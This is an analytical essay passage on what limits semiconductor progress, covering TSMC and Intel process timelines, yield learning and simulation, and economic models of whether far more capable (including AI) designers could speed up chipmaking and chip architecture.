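The economists' model has a single input, research effort, which combines engineers' thinking with the wafers and machines they experiment on. Spending on both grew together for decades, so it is impossible to tell from the totals what either would have achieved alone. Some people believe that more or better thinking would bring more progress. Others argue that every idea has to wait for experiments, machines and a factory, so extra thinking would mostly add to the ideas already waiting. Which view is closer to the truth depends largely on how far thinking can replace experiments and how much of the time between an idea and a product is spent waiting.

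In July 2026, C.C. Wei told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". The dates of TSMC's own projects largely support him, though TSMC benefits if customers believe that rivals need years to catch up, and Wei often uses the phrase when analysts ask about competitors.

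### From the laboratory to a test wafer

Research on new materials and devices takes longest and is the hardest to schedule. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than thirty years to go from first images to commercial chips. imec's forksheet transistor, proposed in 2017, is expected around 2030.

Two-dimensional materials show why this stage is hard to plan. Physicists understand well why transistors made from them should leak less, and the obstacles are the manufacturing problems already described. Wong and colleagues link the poor p-type transistors to processing defects that shift them towards n-type. Several laboratories have reported low-resistance contacts, but often at voltages that no product would use. A chip needs contact resistance below 100 ohm-micrometres with under 1 V on the gate and under 0.1 V between source and drain.

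Even changing one metal can take this kind of work. Samsung replaced tungsten with molybdenum in the gates of its flash memory, which cut contact resistance by 40 per cent and improved reading time by more than 30 per cent. But molybdenum oxidises easily, and stress in the film can warp or crack the wafer. Samsung solved this by growing a thin layer of molybdenum nitride, converting it to pure metal and building the rest of the film on top.

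Once a device works in the laboratory, engineers have to fit it into a complete manufacturing process, and the time a wafer takes to go through the fab starts to matter. The Semiconductor Industry Association has put this time at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. An engineer who changes an early step in an advanced process therefore waits three to five months to see the full effect, and can repeat this about three times a year.

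Fabs get around this by running "short loops", which put a wafer through only the steps in question and give an answer in days or weeks, and by testing many variants side by side. Side-by-side tests cover more ideas, but engineers can't use the result of one to choose the next. Doubling the number of wafers doubles the variants in each round and still leaves only three rounds.

### Yield learning and factory building

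Yield learning is the work of finding and removing the causes of chip failures. Engineers prefer to start with SRAM because its cells form a regular grid. A tester can give the exact row and column of a bad bit, so engineers can cut the wafer open there, examine it under an electron microscope, change a manufacturing step and run more wafers.

In July TSMC reported a yield of close to 90 per cent on a 256-megabit SRAM made with A14. At the density TSMC plans, a memory of this size covers only about 5 mm². If defects are scattered at random and the memory has no spare cells, that yield means about 20 defects per 1,000 mm². At that rate only 14 per cent of 100 mm² phone processors would work. TSMC would have to cut defects twentyfold to reach one per 1,000 mm², the rate in the earlier examples. It plans trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, so it would need to halve the defects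 every five or six months, while a full test wafer takes three to five months to come back. Test memories usually do have spare cells, which would make the actual defect rate higher than this estimate.

Learning continues after production begins. N3 went into volume production in late 2022, but TSMC did not expect the node's gross margin to reach the company average until the second half of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Higher prices probably helped, so better yield does not explain all of the improvement. TSMC also keeps the first fabs for its newest node in Taiwan, because production staff have to work closely with researchers while the process is still changing.

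Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up. The N3 fabs now under way are a useful check on these figures, because N3 is an old process by the industry's standards and needs no new ideas. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but it expects volume production there only in the second half of 2027. Installing and testing the machines and bringing up production would therefore take 15 to 20 months after the building is complete.

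Customers also need time to adopt a technology. Wei estimated that a customer needs about five years to understand it, use it and raise production together with TSMC, as reported in CNA's *迎戰三星英特爾 魏哲家：不是去7-11買牛奶、沒捷徑可走* (2026).

| Stage | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Research on a new way of printing | EUV, first images to chips on sale | more than 30 years |
| Research on a new transistor layout | Forksheet, proposal to A10 | about 13 years (planned) |
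| One trip of a test wafer through the fab | Advanced processes in general | 14–20 weeks |
| Building a fab | Wei's estimate | 2–3 years |
| Finished building to volume production | N3 in Arizona | 15–20 months (planned) |
| Ramping up a fab | Wei's estimate | 1–2 years |
| Development, capacity and ramp together | A14 | 5–7 years |

Terafab, a well-funded newcomer, may soon provide another test of what sets the pace. SpaceX, Tesla and Intel announced the chip factory project in March 2026 to make chips for Elon Musk's companies. Morgan Stanley analysts expect its first commercial chips in mid-2028 at the earliest, according to *TSMC*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. That would be a little over two years after the announcement, within Wei's range for building a fab but before any ramp-up in production.

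Long lead times alone do not make progress slow, because development of successive generations can overlap. TSMC introduces a new generation about every three years although each takes five to seven, so it has about two in development at any time. For A14 to reach production in 2028, work on it must have started between 2021 and 2023, possibly before N3 was in production. More research could make each generation a bigger improvement, or let TSMC develop more generations at once, without shortening the time each one takes. But even a very good idea from 2026 would reach volume production only between 2031 and 2033 if it had to pass through every stage.

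### What simulation shortens

Simulation has replaced some of the waiting, mostly where physicists can write down the equations. Light is the clearest case. Nvidia claimed in 2023 that its chips could cut the time needed to compute a mask's distorted shapes from two weeks to one night. A year later it reported that tests with TSMC ran 45 times faster for curved mask shapes and nearly 60 times faster for conventional ones. Nvidia has an interest in these figures because it sells the chips, but nobody seriously doubts that the speed-up is large.

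Faster software speeds up the whole cycle much less than it speeds up the mask computation. If a new mask takes two weeks of computing and the wafer then spends 16 weeks in the fab, cutting the computing to one night shortens the round from 18 weeks to a little over 16, or by about a tenth. The software probably helps more by letting engineers use mask shapes that print more reliably but used to take too long to compute.

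Device simulation, which solves the equations for charge and current inside a transistor, spares engineers from building every version they want to compare. Samsung used both simulation and measurement to study ruthenium, a possible replacement for copper in the finest wires. It grew ruthenium films in which 99 per cent of the crystals pointed the same way, and measured 46 per cent lower resistance in wires with a cross-section of 300 nm². It then simulated nanosheet transistors with such wires and found that the product of resistance and capacitance, which sets the wire's delay, fell by 26 per cent. Samsung estimated the benefit in a circuit by simulation, but it found out whether the crystals would line up, and how much that would lower the resistance, by making the film.

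Yield is even harder to simulate, because failures often come from things the model leaves out, such as a particle, a residue or an etch that runs slightly deeper at the edge of the wafer. imec has built two layers of ruthenium wiring at a 16 nm pitch, and Wong and colleagues report a yield of more than 80 per cent. Engineers can use a model to guess what causes the remaining failures, but they have to make more wafers to check. Simulation also doesn't shorten the time it takes to process a wafer or build a clean room.

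### Ten times the thinking, the same experiments

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Most inputs fall somewhere in between. The value of extra research effort depends heavily on how well it can substitute for factories and time.

Let T be the amount of thinking and E the number of experiments, both 1 today, and let thinking count for 70 per cent of research. If T rises to 10 and E stays at 1, total research effort becomes:

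| How thinking and experiments combine | Thinking × 10 | Thinking × 1,000 | Thinking × 10, if it counts for only 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitutes: 0.7T + 0.3E | 7.3 | 700 | 3.7 |
| Partial substitutes: T^0.7 × E^0.3 | 5.0 | 126 | 2.0 |
| One after the other: 1 / (0.7/T + 0.3/E) | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Fixed proportions: the smaller of T and E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the row "one after the other", a ten-month project might consist of seven months of thinking and three of waiting for wafers. Ten times the thinking effort cuts the seven months to 0.7 but leaves the three unchanged, so the project takes 3.7 months and runs 2.7 times as fast. Even with unlimited effort, it would still take three months. Doubling the original effort speeds the project up by 54 per cent, but doubling it after the tenfold increase adds only about 10 per cent.

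Over a year or two, extra research effort seems to do little to speed up process development, because engineers have to wait for the wafers they have already designed. Over a decade, it can probably replace some experiments, because better thinking can reduce the number a project needs. Mask software does this, as do test structures that reveal several faults in one run.

### How two papers treat experiments

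*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI systems able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They concede that research also needs experiments and equipment, that some experiments have to run in sequence, and that adding more thinking without more of these other inputs becomes less and less useful. They then estimate how much these limits matter.

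They use the partial-substitutes formula with an exponent of 0.7 on thinking, because wages make up about 70 per cent of American research spending, and set λ, the allowance for duplicated work, at 0.75. To make progress ten times as fast with no limit on experiments, research effort must rise about 21.5-fold (10^(1/0.75)). With experiments fixed, thinking must rise about 80-fold (10^(1/(0.7 × 0.75))), or 3.7 times as much. Sustaining the faster pace for a decade takes much more, since ideas keep getting harder to find. They put the total increase at 600-fold or more without the physical limits and allow 10,000-fold with them, which matches their formula, since 620^(1/0.7) is about 9,800. Their conservative scenario has research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade, so the limits hardly change the conclusion.

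The answer depends on the formula. If thinking has a weight of 0.5, the required increase in thinking goes from 9,800-fold to about 380,000-fold, which still leaves room, but at 0.3 it reaches about two billion-fold, which is too much. If thinking and experiments follow one after the other, as in the ten-month project, research effort can never rise more than 3.3-fold, so no amount of thinking is enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse also test a less favorable version, in which extra researchers find less and less work that can be done in parallel. In that version, a ten-million-fold rise in research speeds up progress only about 13-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and they acknowledge that the case is then no longer clear.

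Their other reasons for expecting fast progress apply unevenly to chips. One is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and software could advance quickly while slower fields lag. That may hold for technology as a whole, but it doesn't help the slower fields, which may well include chip manufacturing. Another is that simulation can stand in for experiments, for example in materials science. But the main problem with two-dimensional materials is defects from processing, where simulation has helped least. Their best argument for chips is that abundant thinking would make experiments much better, because far more work could go into designing each run and analyzing its data. That would be useful to a fab that gets only three full rounds a year. They also expect people to build more equipment and run more experiments once experiments are what limits research. Chipmakers could do so,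 but only at the price and speed of new fabs.

Cunningham and colleagues, who study AI research, avoid choosing a formula by assuming that a laboratory spends its budget as well as it can. If another dollar of experiments brought more progress than another dollar of researchers, the laboratory would move money to experiments until the two brought equal progress. Under that assumption, a small increase in an input raises research effort in proportion to that input's share of the budget. A chip research line that spent 40 per cent of its budget on people and 60 per cent on wafers and machines would get about 4 per cent more research effort from 10 per cent more people.

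This works only for small changes. In the ten-month project, thinking falls from 70 per cent of the time to 19 per cent after the tenfold increase, and its value falls accordingly. Cunningham and colleagues expect the same in AI research if researchers and computing for experiments are strong complements. They report that an earlier attempt to measure this, using changes in the relative prices of the two, was inconclusive. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A chipmaker could ask its process engineers the same question, with wafers in place of computing. The answers would be better evidence of the value of thinking in chip research than the spending totals since 1971.

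### Intel's 10 nm process

Intel fell years behind schedule on its 10 nm process despite a large research budget. It had planned to introduce 10 nm chips around 2016. In 2015 it moved the date to the second half of 2017, and in 2018, after shipping a few laptop processors, it postponed volume production to 2019. From 2015 to 2019 it spent between $12 billion and $13.5 billion a year on research, more than four times as much as TSMC, although Intel's budget also covered processor design. TSMC had its comparable 7 nm process in volume production in 2018.

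Intel and TSMC both used immersion scanners, so equipment alone does not explain the difference. Intel aimed to make 10 nm 2.7 times as dense as its 14 nm process, which made the finest wires harder to produce. With immersion scanners, one round of the sidewall method can reach a pitch of about 38 nm. TSMC stayed within that limit by choosing 40 nm for its finest wires. Intel chose 36 nm and had to use the method twice, which added steps and errors. Intel also put cobalt in its lowest wiring layers and placed contacts on top of the working part of the gate, both for the first time in volume production. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, blamed the density target and the amount of multiple patterning. His successor, Bob Swan, also said that Intel had been too ambitious.

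Putting several new techniques into one process makes delay much more likely. If four untried techniques each have an independent 70 per cent chance of being ready on time, there is only a 24 per cent chance that all four will be. Combining techniques also slows yield learning, because any of them could have caused a chip to fail.

Intel had far more money for research than TSMC but took years longer to fix its process, which is awkward for the view that progress depends on research. Money could not give Intel more rounds of test wafers in a year. In January 2026, Wei made a similar claim about Intel's current efforts, reported in DonanımHaber's *TSMC’den Intel'e net mesaj*. He argued that rivals cannot beat TSMC with capital alone, because they must also prepare production lines, qualify customers' designs and build enough capacity.

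But better judgement could have avoided Intel's original mistake, or at least made it smaller. A 40 nm pitch would have slightly reduced density and saved a whole round of patterning, as TSMC's engineers evidently saw. It is less clear how much Intel could have known in advance. Its engineers had succeeded with ambitious targets before, and the defect rates that made this one fail only showed up on test wafers. Intel has since changed how it experiments. Before combining backside power with nanosheet transistors in 18A, it tried backside power on a separate test process with its older FinFETs, so that it could trace a failure to one cause.

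## What a more capable designer would gain

Intel lost years on its 10 nm process partly because its engineers chose a 36 nm wire pitch where TSMC's chose 40 nm, so one better judgement can be worth more than a large research budget. Economists have estimated how much research chipmakers paid for, but nobody has measured what better researchers would have done with the same money. Design intelligence is the amount and quality of the thinking that people or software put into chips and the processes that make them, and how much more of it would help remains an open question.

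Writers on the future of AI have long debated how much a more capable designer would gain, and they often cite chips because few technologies have such a long and regular record. Some conclude from the rising research effort that even much more capable designers would soon face diminishing returns. Others answer that humans did all of this research, so the record is a poor guide to what better minds could do.

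### Fishing from the same pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that self-improving AI systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts the rapid growth that is supposed to follow. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest live deeper and are harder to fool. One of his examples is drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Another is chips, for which he cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found.

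Thorstad argues that a more capable designer would still face fishing-out, because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first, and the rest are then harder for everyone. He allows that machines would have an advantage in one respect, because research also gets harder as the body of knowledge that people must learn before adding to it grows, and machines would be good at learning it. He also concedes that fishing-out may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge, but it does matter for a process that is supposed to continue through many orders of magnitude.

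The 18-fold figure supports the sceptical view less than it seems to, because it mostly reflects how much the industry raised its effort, and β was only 0.2. Whether a self-improving technology speeds up depends on β and on how much each improvement adds to the ability to make the next. Suppose every doubling of transistors gave chipmakers more research effort, because better chips run better research software. Progress would speed up if the extra effort exceeded what the next doubling needed. At a β of 0.2, each doubling needs 15 per cent more effort than the last. At a β of 1.1, roughly what TSMC's current plans imply, it needs 114 per cent more (2^1.1 = 2.14). Chips are therefore among the worst examples a sceptic could choose if judged on the long record, but a much better one if judged on the record since about 2020.

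Thorstad argues separately that better hardware adds little ability. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase by a factor of 33 million, and he thinks few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed amount of ability instead of a fixed percentage, the feedback weakens over time and progress slows even when β is small.

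The estimated gain from a more capable designer depends heavily on how capability is measured. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Nobody knows whether the ability to design a transistor is more like the rating or the odds.

There is at least a rough measurement for AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on a standard index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. (The match with the chip figure above is a coincidence.) Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. The estimate supports Thorstad's doubts about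 the present more than those about the future.

### Engineers whose brains stayed the same

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) starts from almost the same facts as Thorstad and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Intel invested exponentially more in each generation of processors, but computing power doubled in less time than the investment did. Meanwhile, the researchers' brains stayed the same, at about 1,250 cubic centimetres. He thinks the pace of Moore's law depended on how quickly the problems got harder and how fast human engineers could solve them, so faster engineers should have produced a faster Moore's law.

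The futurist Ray Kurzweil had a chart that showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain and later a billion human brains, all on one steady trend. Yudkowsky once asked him why the trend should stay the same once minds with that much computing power existed. Kurzweil answered on the spot that those minds would be what kept Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thought this required an odd coincidence, because chips would have to become harder to improve at exactly the rate their designers became more capable.

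Taken literally, Yudkowsky's reasoning gives an absurd result. If researchers ran on computers and the first doubling in computer speed took 18 months, the next would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. The whole series (18 + 9 + 4.5 + ...) would take 36 months, after which speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this, but uses it to show which way a forecast errs when it leaves out the designers' own speed. He also considers minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange to expect them to take 18 months to develop the next generation of hardware.

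This dispute stems from a disagreement about method. One side trusts observed trends because forecasters who reason from the details of a project are usually too optimistic. Yudkowsky instead appeals to the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in the 1970s that a relationship seen under one policy can break when the policy changes. Economists had seen unemployment fall when inflation rose, but once governments tried to exploit this, people came to expect inflation and the pattern shifted. Moore's law could likewise hold only as long as human engineers do the work. Yudkowsky admits that models of hidden causes are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error.

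His premise that the engineers stayed the same is true of their brains, but by 2014 they had simulators, design software and decades of published results that their predecessors in 1971 lacked, and much of that software ran on the chips they had made. So the record already includes some of the feedback from better chips to better chip research. In an earlier post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time would have been about nineteen months instead of eighteen if Intel's engineers had worked on far slower computers, and about seventeen if they had worked on far faster ones, though he noted that he didn't work at Intel. If he is right, better tools contributed little and the record is close to what fixed ability can do. But his guess is hard to reconcile with a chip of two billion transistors, which nobody could lay out by hand.

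Yudkowsky's other concession matters more for factories. He writes that thinking faster would mostly leave astronomers twice as frustrated about telescope time, because they already use their instruments every minute. Laboratories that close at night, however, must be limited by their researchers, since they would move faster if the researchers needed no sleep. By this test, better thinkers would speed up chip design much more than process development, because design offices close at night, while leading-edge fabs run around the clock and take months to finish test wafers. Yudkowsky also expects a self-improving AI to spread to existing computers and improve its own algorithms before it waits for new chip factories, which he considers a slow investment. He therefore does not expect Moore's law to play much of a role in a rapid rise of machine intelligence.

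### Ten times the effort for ten years

The economists' model gives an idea of how much the difference in β matters. Suppose that research effort jumped to ten times its present level and stayed there for a decade. At the start, progress would also be ten times as fast. With effort held at that level, the formula used earlier for constant effort becomes

A = (1 + β × 10g × t)^(1/β)

where A is transistor density relative to the start, g is the growth rate before the jump and t is 10 years.

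In a field like chipmaking before about 2015, β is 0.2 and g is 35 per cent. The bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 10 = 8, and 8^(1/0.2) is 8^5, or 32,768, which is 15 doublings. In a field like chipmaking now, if β is 1.1 and g is 6 per cent, the bracket is 1 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 10 = 7.6, and 7.6^(1/1.1) is about 6.3, or 2.7 doublings.

The next table adds cases in which thinking increases tenfold but the number of experiments stays the same, using two of the previous section's ways of combining them.

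| Research effort over the ten years | Doublings if β = 0.2 and growth starts at 35% | Doublings if β = 1.1 and growth starts at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at its present level | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Keeps growing at about 7% a year | 5 | 0.9 |
| Ten times the thinking, one step after the other with experiments (2.7 times the effort) | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Ten times the thinking, partly replacing experiments (5 times the effort) | 11 | 1.9 |
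| Ten times everything | 15 | 2.7 |

Tenfold effort brings about three times the progress of an ordinary decade in both columns, even though β is more than five times as high in one as in the other. In steady growth, effort rises at β times the rate of progress, and in both cases that means effort grows by about 7 per cent a year. Ten years at ten times the effort add up to as much research as thirty years of growth at 7 per cent, so the industry gets thirty years of progress in ten. β and the starting rate of progress determine how much progress that is. The boost fades over the decade, as growth falls from 350 per cent a year to 44 in the left-hand column, barely above its rate before the jump, and from 60 per cent to 8 in the right-hand column.

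If researchers duplicate each other's work as much as Bloom and colleagues assume in their alternative estimate, the bottom row drops to about 13 and 2.3 doublings.

This calculation ignores physical limits. At TechInsights' estimate of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for N2, each transistor takes up about 3,200 nm² of chip area. After the 15 doublings in the left-hand column, it would have a tenth of a square nanometre, less than one silicon atom takes up on the surface of the crystal. Stacking transistors would help, but reaching that density would take thousands of layers. The right-hand column, at roughly 500 nm² per transistor, is at least imaginable, although it is still about twice as dense as imec expects in 2038. A constant β is a reasonable summary of the past, but physical limits would make it wrong at densities the formula still allows.

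### Effort that grows faster than the difficulty

A tenfold increase is small compared with what some writers expect. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model in which ideas get harder to find. Human research effort rises by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the combined cognitive work of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year. Once the AI total is comparable to the human total, they argue, total research effort will grow at something like the AI rate, which is fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of each new discovery.

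They estimate that a century of progress in a decade takes about 600 times the research effort, and the same calculation can be done for chips. For the whole economy, they assume that effort normally grows 4 per cent a year, so ten times the progress needs an initial 21.5-fold jump in effort and then growth of 40 per cent a year for ten years. Effort in chips grew by 7 per cent a year, so it would have to grow by 70 per cent instead. Ten years of that multiplies effort by about 200, or roughly 4,300 with the initial jump. That is still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

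In theory, then, automated research could easily outpace the rising difficulty of improving chips. But a century of progress at the 1971 to 2014 pace would take 50 doublings, and even 15 are impossible in a single layer. The argument is about the average of all technology, and a field that depends on packing things closer together is an obvious candidate to fall behind that average.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, considers what might follow once AI matches people at most cognitive work. It breaks the yearly growth in usable computing for AI into three factors. Hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms need a third as much computing for the same result. Together these multiply usable computing by a little over 11 each year, which the report rounds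 down to 10.

Better chips are the smallest of the three factors and account for about a sixth of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The supply of automated researchers could therefore keep growing fast for a while even if chips hardly improved, which makes the argument less circular than it first appears. But the spending has to buy hardware that fabs can actually make. At 2.5-fold a year, spending would rise almost a hundredfold in five years, whereas TSMC's capital budget has risen a little more than fourfold in seven. Even if spending stayed flat, the other two factors would cut the cost of a given AI workload at least fourfold each year, by the report's estimate.

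Genewein and colleagues do not claim that automated research will outpace the growing difficulty of progress. They write that progress will be slow if each step in ability needs exponentially more computing, and exponential if ability grows in proportion to computing. It could be faster still if AI improves AI, though they cite Thorstad for the point that sustained faster-than-exponential growth is a strong assumption. They expect frictions to slow growth eventually, producing an S-shaped curve, but consider the timing unknown because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

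### Whether more researchers are evidence about better ones

All of these calculations treat research effort as one quantity, in which a brilliant engineer counts as some number of average ones. Bloom and colleagues set that number by pay. If ability varies far more than pay, as Guzey and colleagues argue, then Bloom and colleagues measured growth in the number of researchers fairly well but hardly measured growth in their quality.

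Yudkowsky would expect a given amount of computing power to achieve the least if used to run more minds, more if used to run larger or faster ones, and the most if used to run better-designed ones. A fast worker can do a team's work one task at a time, but a team can't always divide up a fast worker's tasks, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He observes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to bring out generations of chips twice as fast. More minds also can't always make up for worse design, since no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a human engineer.

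He also describes a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet in 1999 against more than fifty thousand people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about five thousand people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had read the team's public discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence considerably. Even if he had not, the game shows the limits of combining people who can only talk to each other, and is little evidence about combining copies of a program that can share everything they have learnt.

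The blog Slate Star Codex lists several explanations for the slow pace of science. In a more extreme one, a field with five geniuses and five competent careerists makes as much progress as one with five geniuses and half a million careerists. If chipmaking worked like that, the research that mattered would hardly have grown since 1971, β would be close to zero, and a few more geniuses would speed up progress a great deal. Chipmaking probably doesn't work like that, because chipmakers pay their engineers out of profits and would have every reason to dismiss those who added nothing, and because much of the work, such as tracing the causes of failed chips, takes many competent people.

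A milder version of this claim has some support. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, which attributes about half of what looks like duplicated work to a fall in the average ability of researchers. The most able people go into research first, so a growing profession recruits less able people. Copies of a capable AI system would not get worse as their number grew, so on this view ten times as many copies would contribute more than ten times as many human recruits. A fall in average ability would also mean that economists have overstated the growth in quality-adjusted effort, and therefore β. If the ability of chip researchers had fallen by the factor of four that Guzey and colleagues suppose, quality-adjusted effort since 1971 would have risen only 4.5-fold, and β would be about 0.1 instead of 0.2.

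The philosopher David Chalmers argues that small gains in design ability may bring large gains in results. He writes that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, but could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He also doubts that the difference was small. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been just as intelligent without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

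The objection fits chips well. TSMC's better judgement at 7 nm saved it a delay, but did not give it a process that others could never have built. The range of ability among human engineers is also narrow compared with the gap Yudkowsky has in mind, and no company has hired from outside that range. The record since 1971 therefore contains a lot of evidence about adding engineers of roughly the same kind, a little about choosing better ones, and none about minds of a different kind. Even a much better mind could not make a silicon gate much shorter than 10 nm without leakage, or get a wafer through the fab faster.

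### Better designs on the same transistors

If better thinking helps process development less than it helps other parts of chipmaking, a more capable designer may gain more by improving what people build with the transistors they already have. Sankaralingam (2026) argues this most strongly in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*. He works at Nvidia and writes about architecture, the choice of a processor's working parts and how they fit together. Because each new process now adds less density, he calls architecture the main and perhaps the only way left to improve performance.

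He says human teams examine 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation, but even a simplified processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings of ten values each has about 10^36 possible versions. (The paper prints 10^39, but its own factors multiply to 10^36.) Most of those versions are bad or nearly identical, so the count doesn't show how much better the best undiscovered design is than the one on sale, which is what matters.

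Sankaralingam's example of a missed opportunity is more persuasive. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, fetching so much data from memory at each step that the arithmetic units are mostly idle. A chip built for one phase is inefficient in the other. He reports that using different hardware for the two would raise throughput by 1.8 to 2.5 times, and that every major chip company kept selling one uniform design for years although the imbalance was easy to calculate.

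He proposes using language models to generate thousands of designs a week and test them in simulation. In 165 trials, the software received a published design problem without its solution, and 95 per cent of the runs produced a workable mechanism. About a third rediscovered the published solution, and most of the rest found another valid one. The trials did not test what he considers the harder and rarer skill, finding the right problem, because people had already chosen the problems. The published solutions may also have been in the general-purpose models' training data. He predicts that purely human research on architecture will be obsolete within two years, which will have to be confirmed in chips on sale.

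According to estimates credited to Davies and Sankaralingam, moving from 12 nm to 3 nm would speed up transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, by at most 2.9 times, while specialised chips made at 12 nm can beat general-purpose ones made at 7 nm. Logic density rose almost eightfold from N16, the close relative of 12 nm, to N3E, so well under half of the extra density would turn into speed. A 2.9-fold gain over the three steps from 12 to 7, 5 and 3 nm averages about 1.4 times per step. On these figures, splitting the two phases of a language model's work would be worth roughly two generations of manufacturing.

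Both results are provisional, and neither makes new processes pointless. Specialised chips made at 12 nm beat general-purpose ones made at 7 nm, but a specialised chip made at 3 nm should beat both. The ceiling of 2.9 applies to one family of programs and depends on assumptions about memory and power. It also doesn't account for how long such programs will stay in use, and a chip tailored to them may be of little use for whatever comes next. Each new design also costs money, and a large part of the gain comes only once, when a specialised chip replaces a general-purpose one. After that, improvements get harder for designers to find too.

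Chess gives some idea of how much better design can achieve on fixed hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program on an ordinary Intel processor. Deep Rybka 3 had about a fifth of the computing power, 2.4 billion operations a second against 11.8 billion, but its rating was 500 points higher, enough to win roughly eighteen times as often as it lost. The comparison overstates the gain from software, because Deep Blue did most of its searching on custom chess chips that the 11.8 billion figure leaves out. Those chips were also an early example of a specialised design doing what a general processor of the time could not.

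Architecture has a practical advantage for a more capable designer because most of the testing happens in software. The designer can reject thousands of alternatives before having one made on an existing process, whereas developing a new process takes years of repeated rounds of test wafers. The final chip still spends months in the fab, and if it has a mistake, the corrected one takes as long again.
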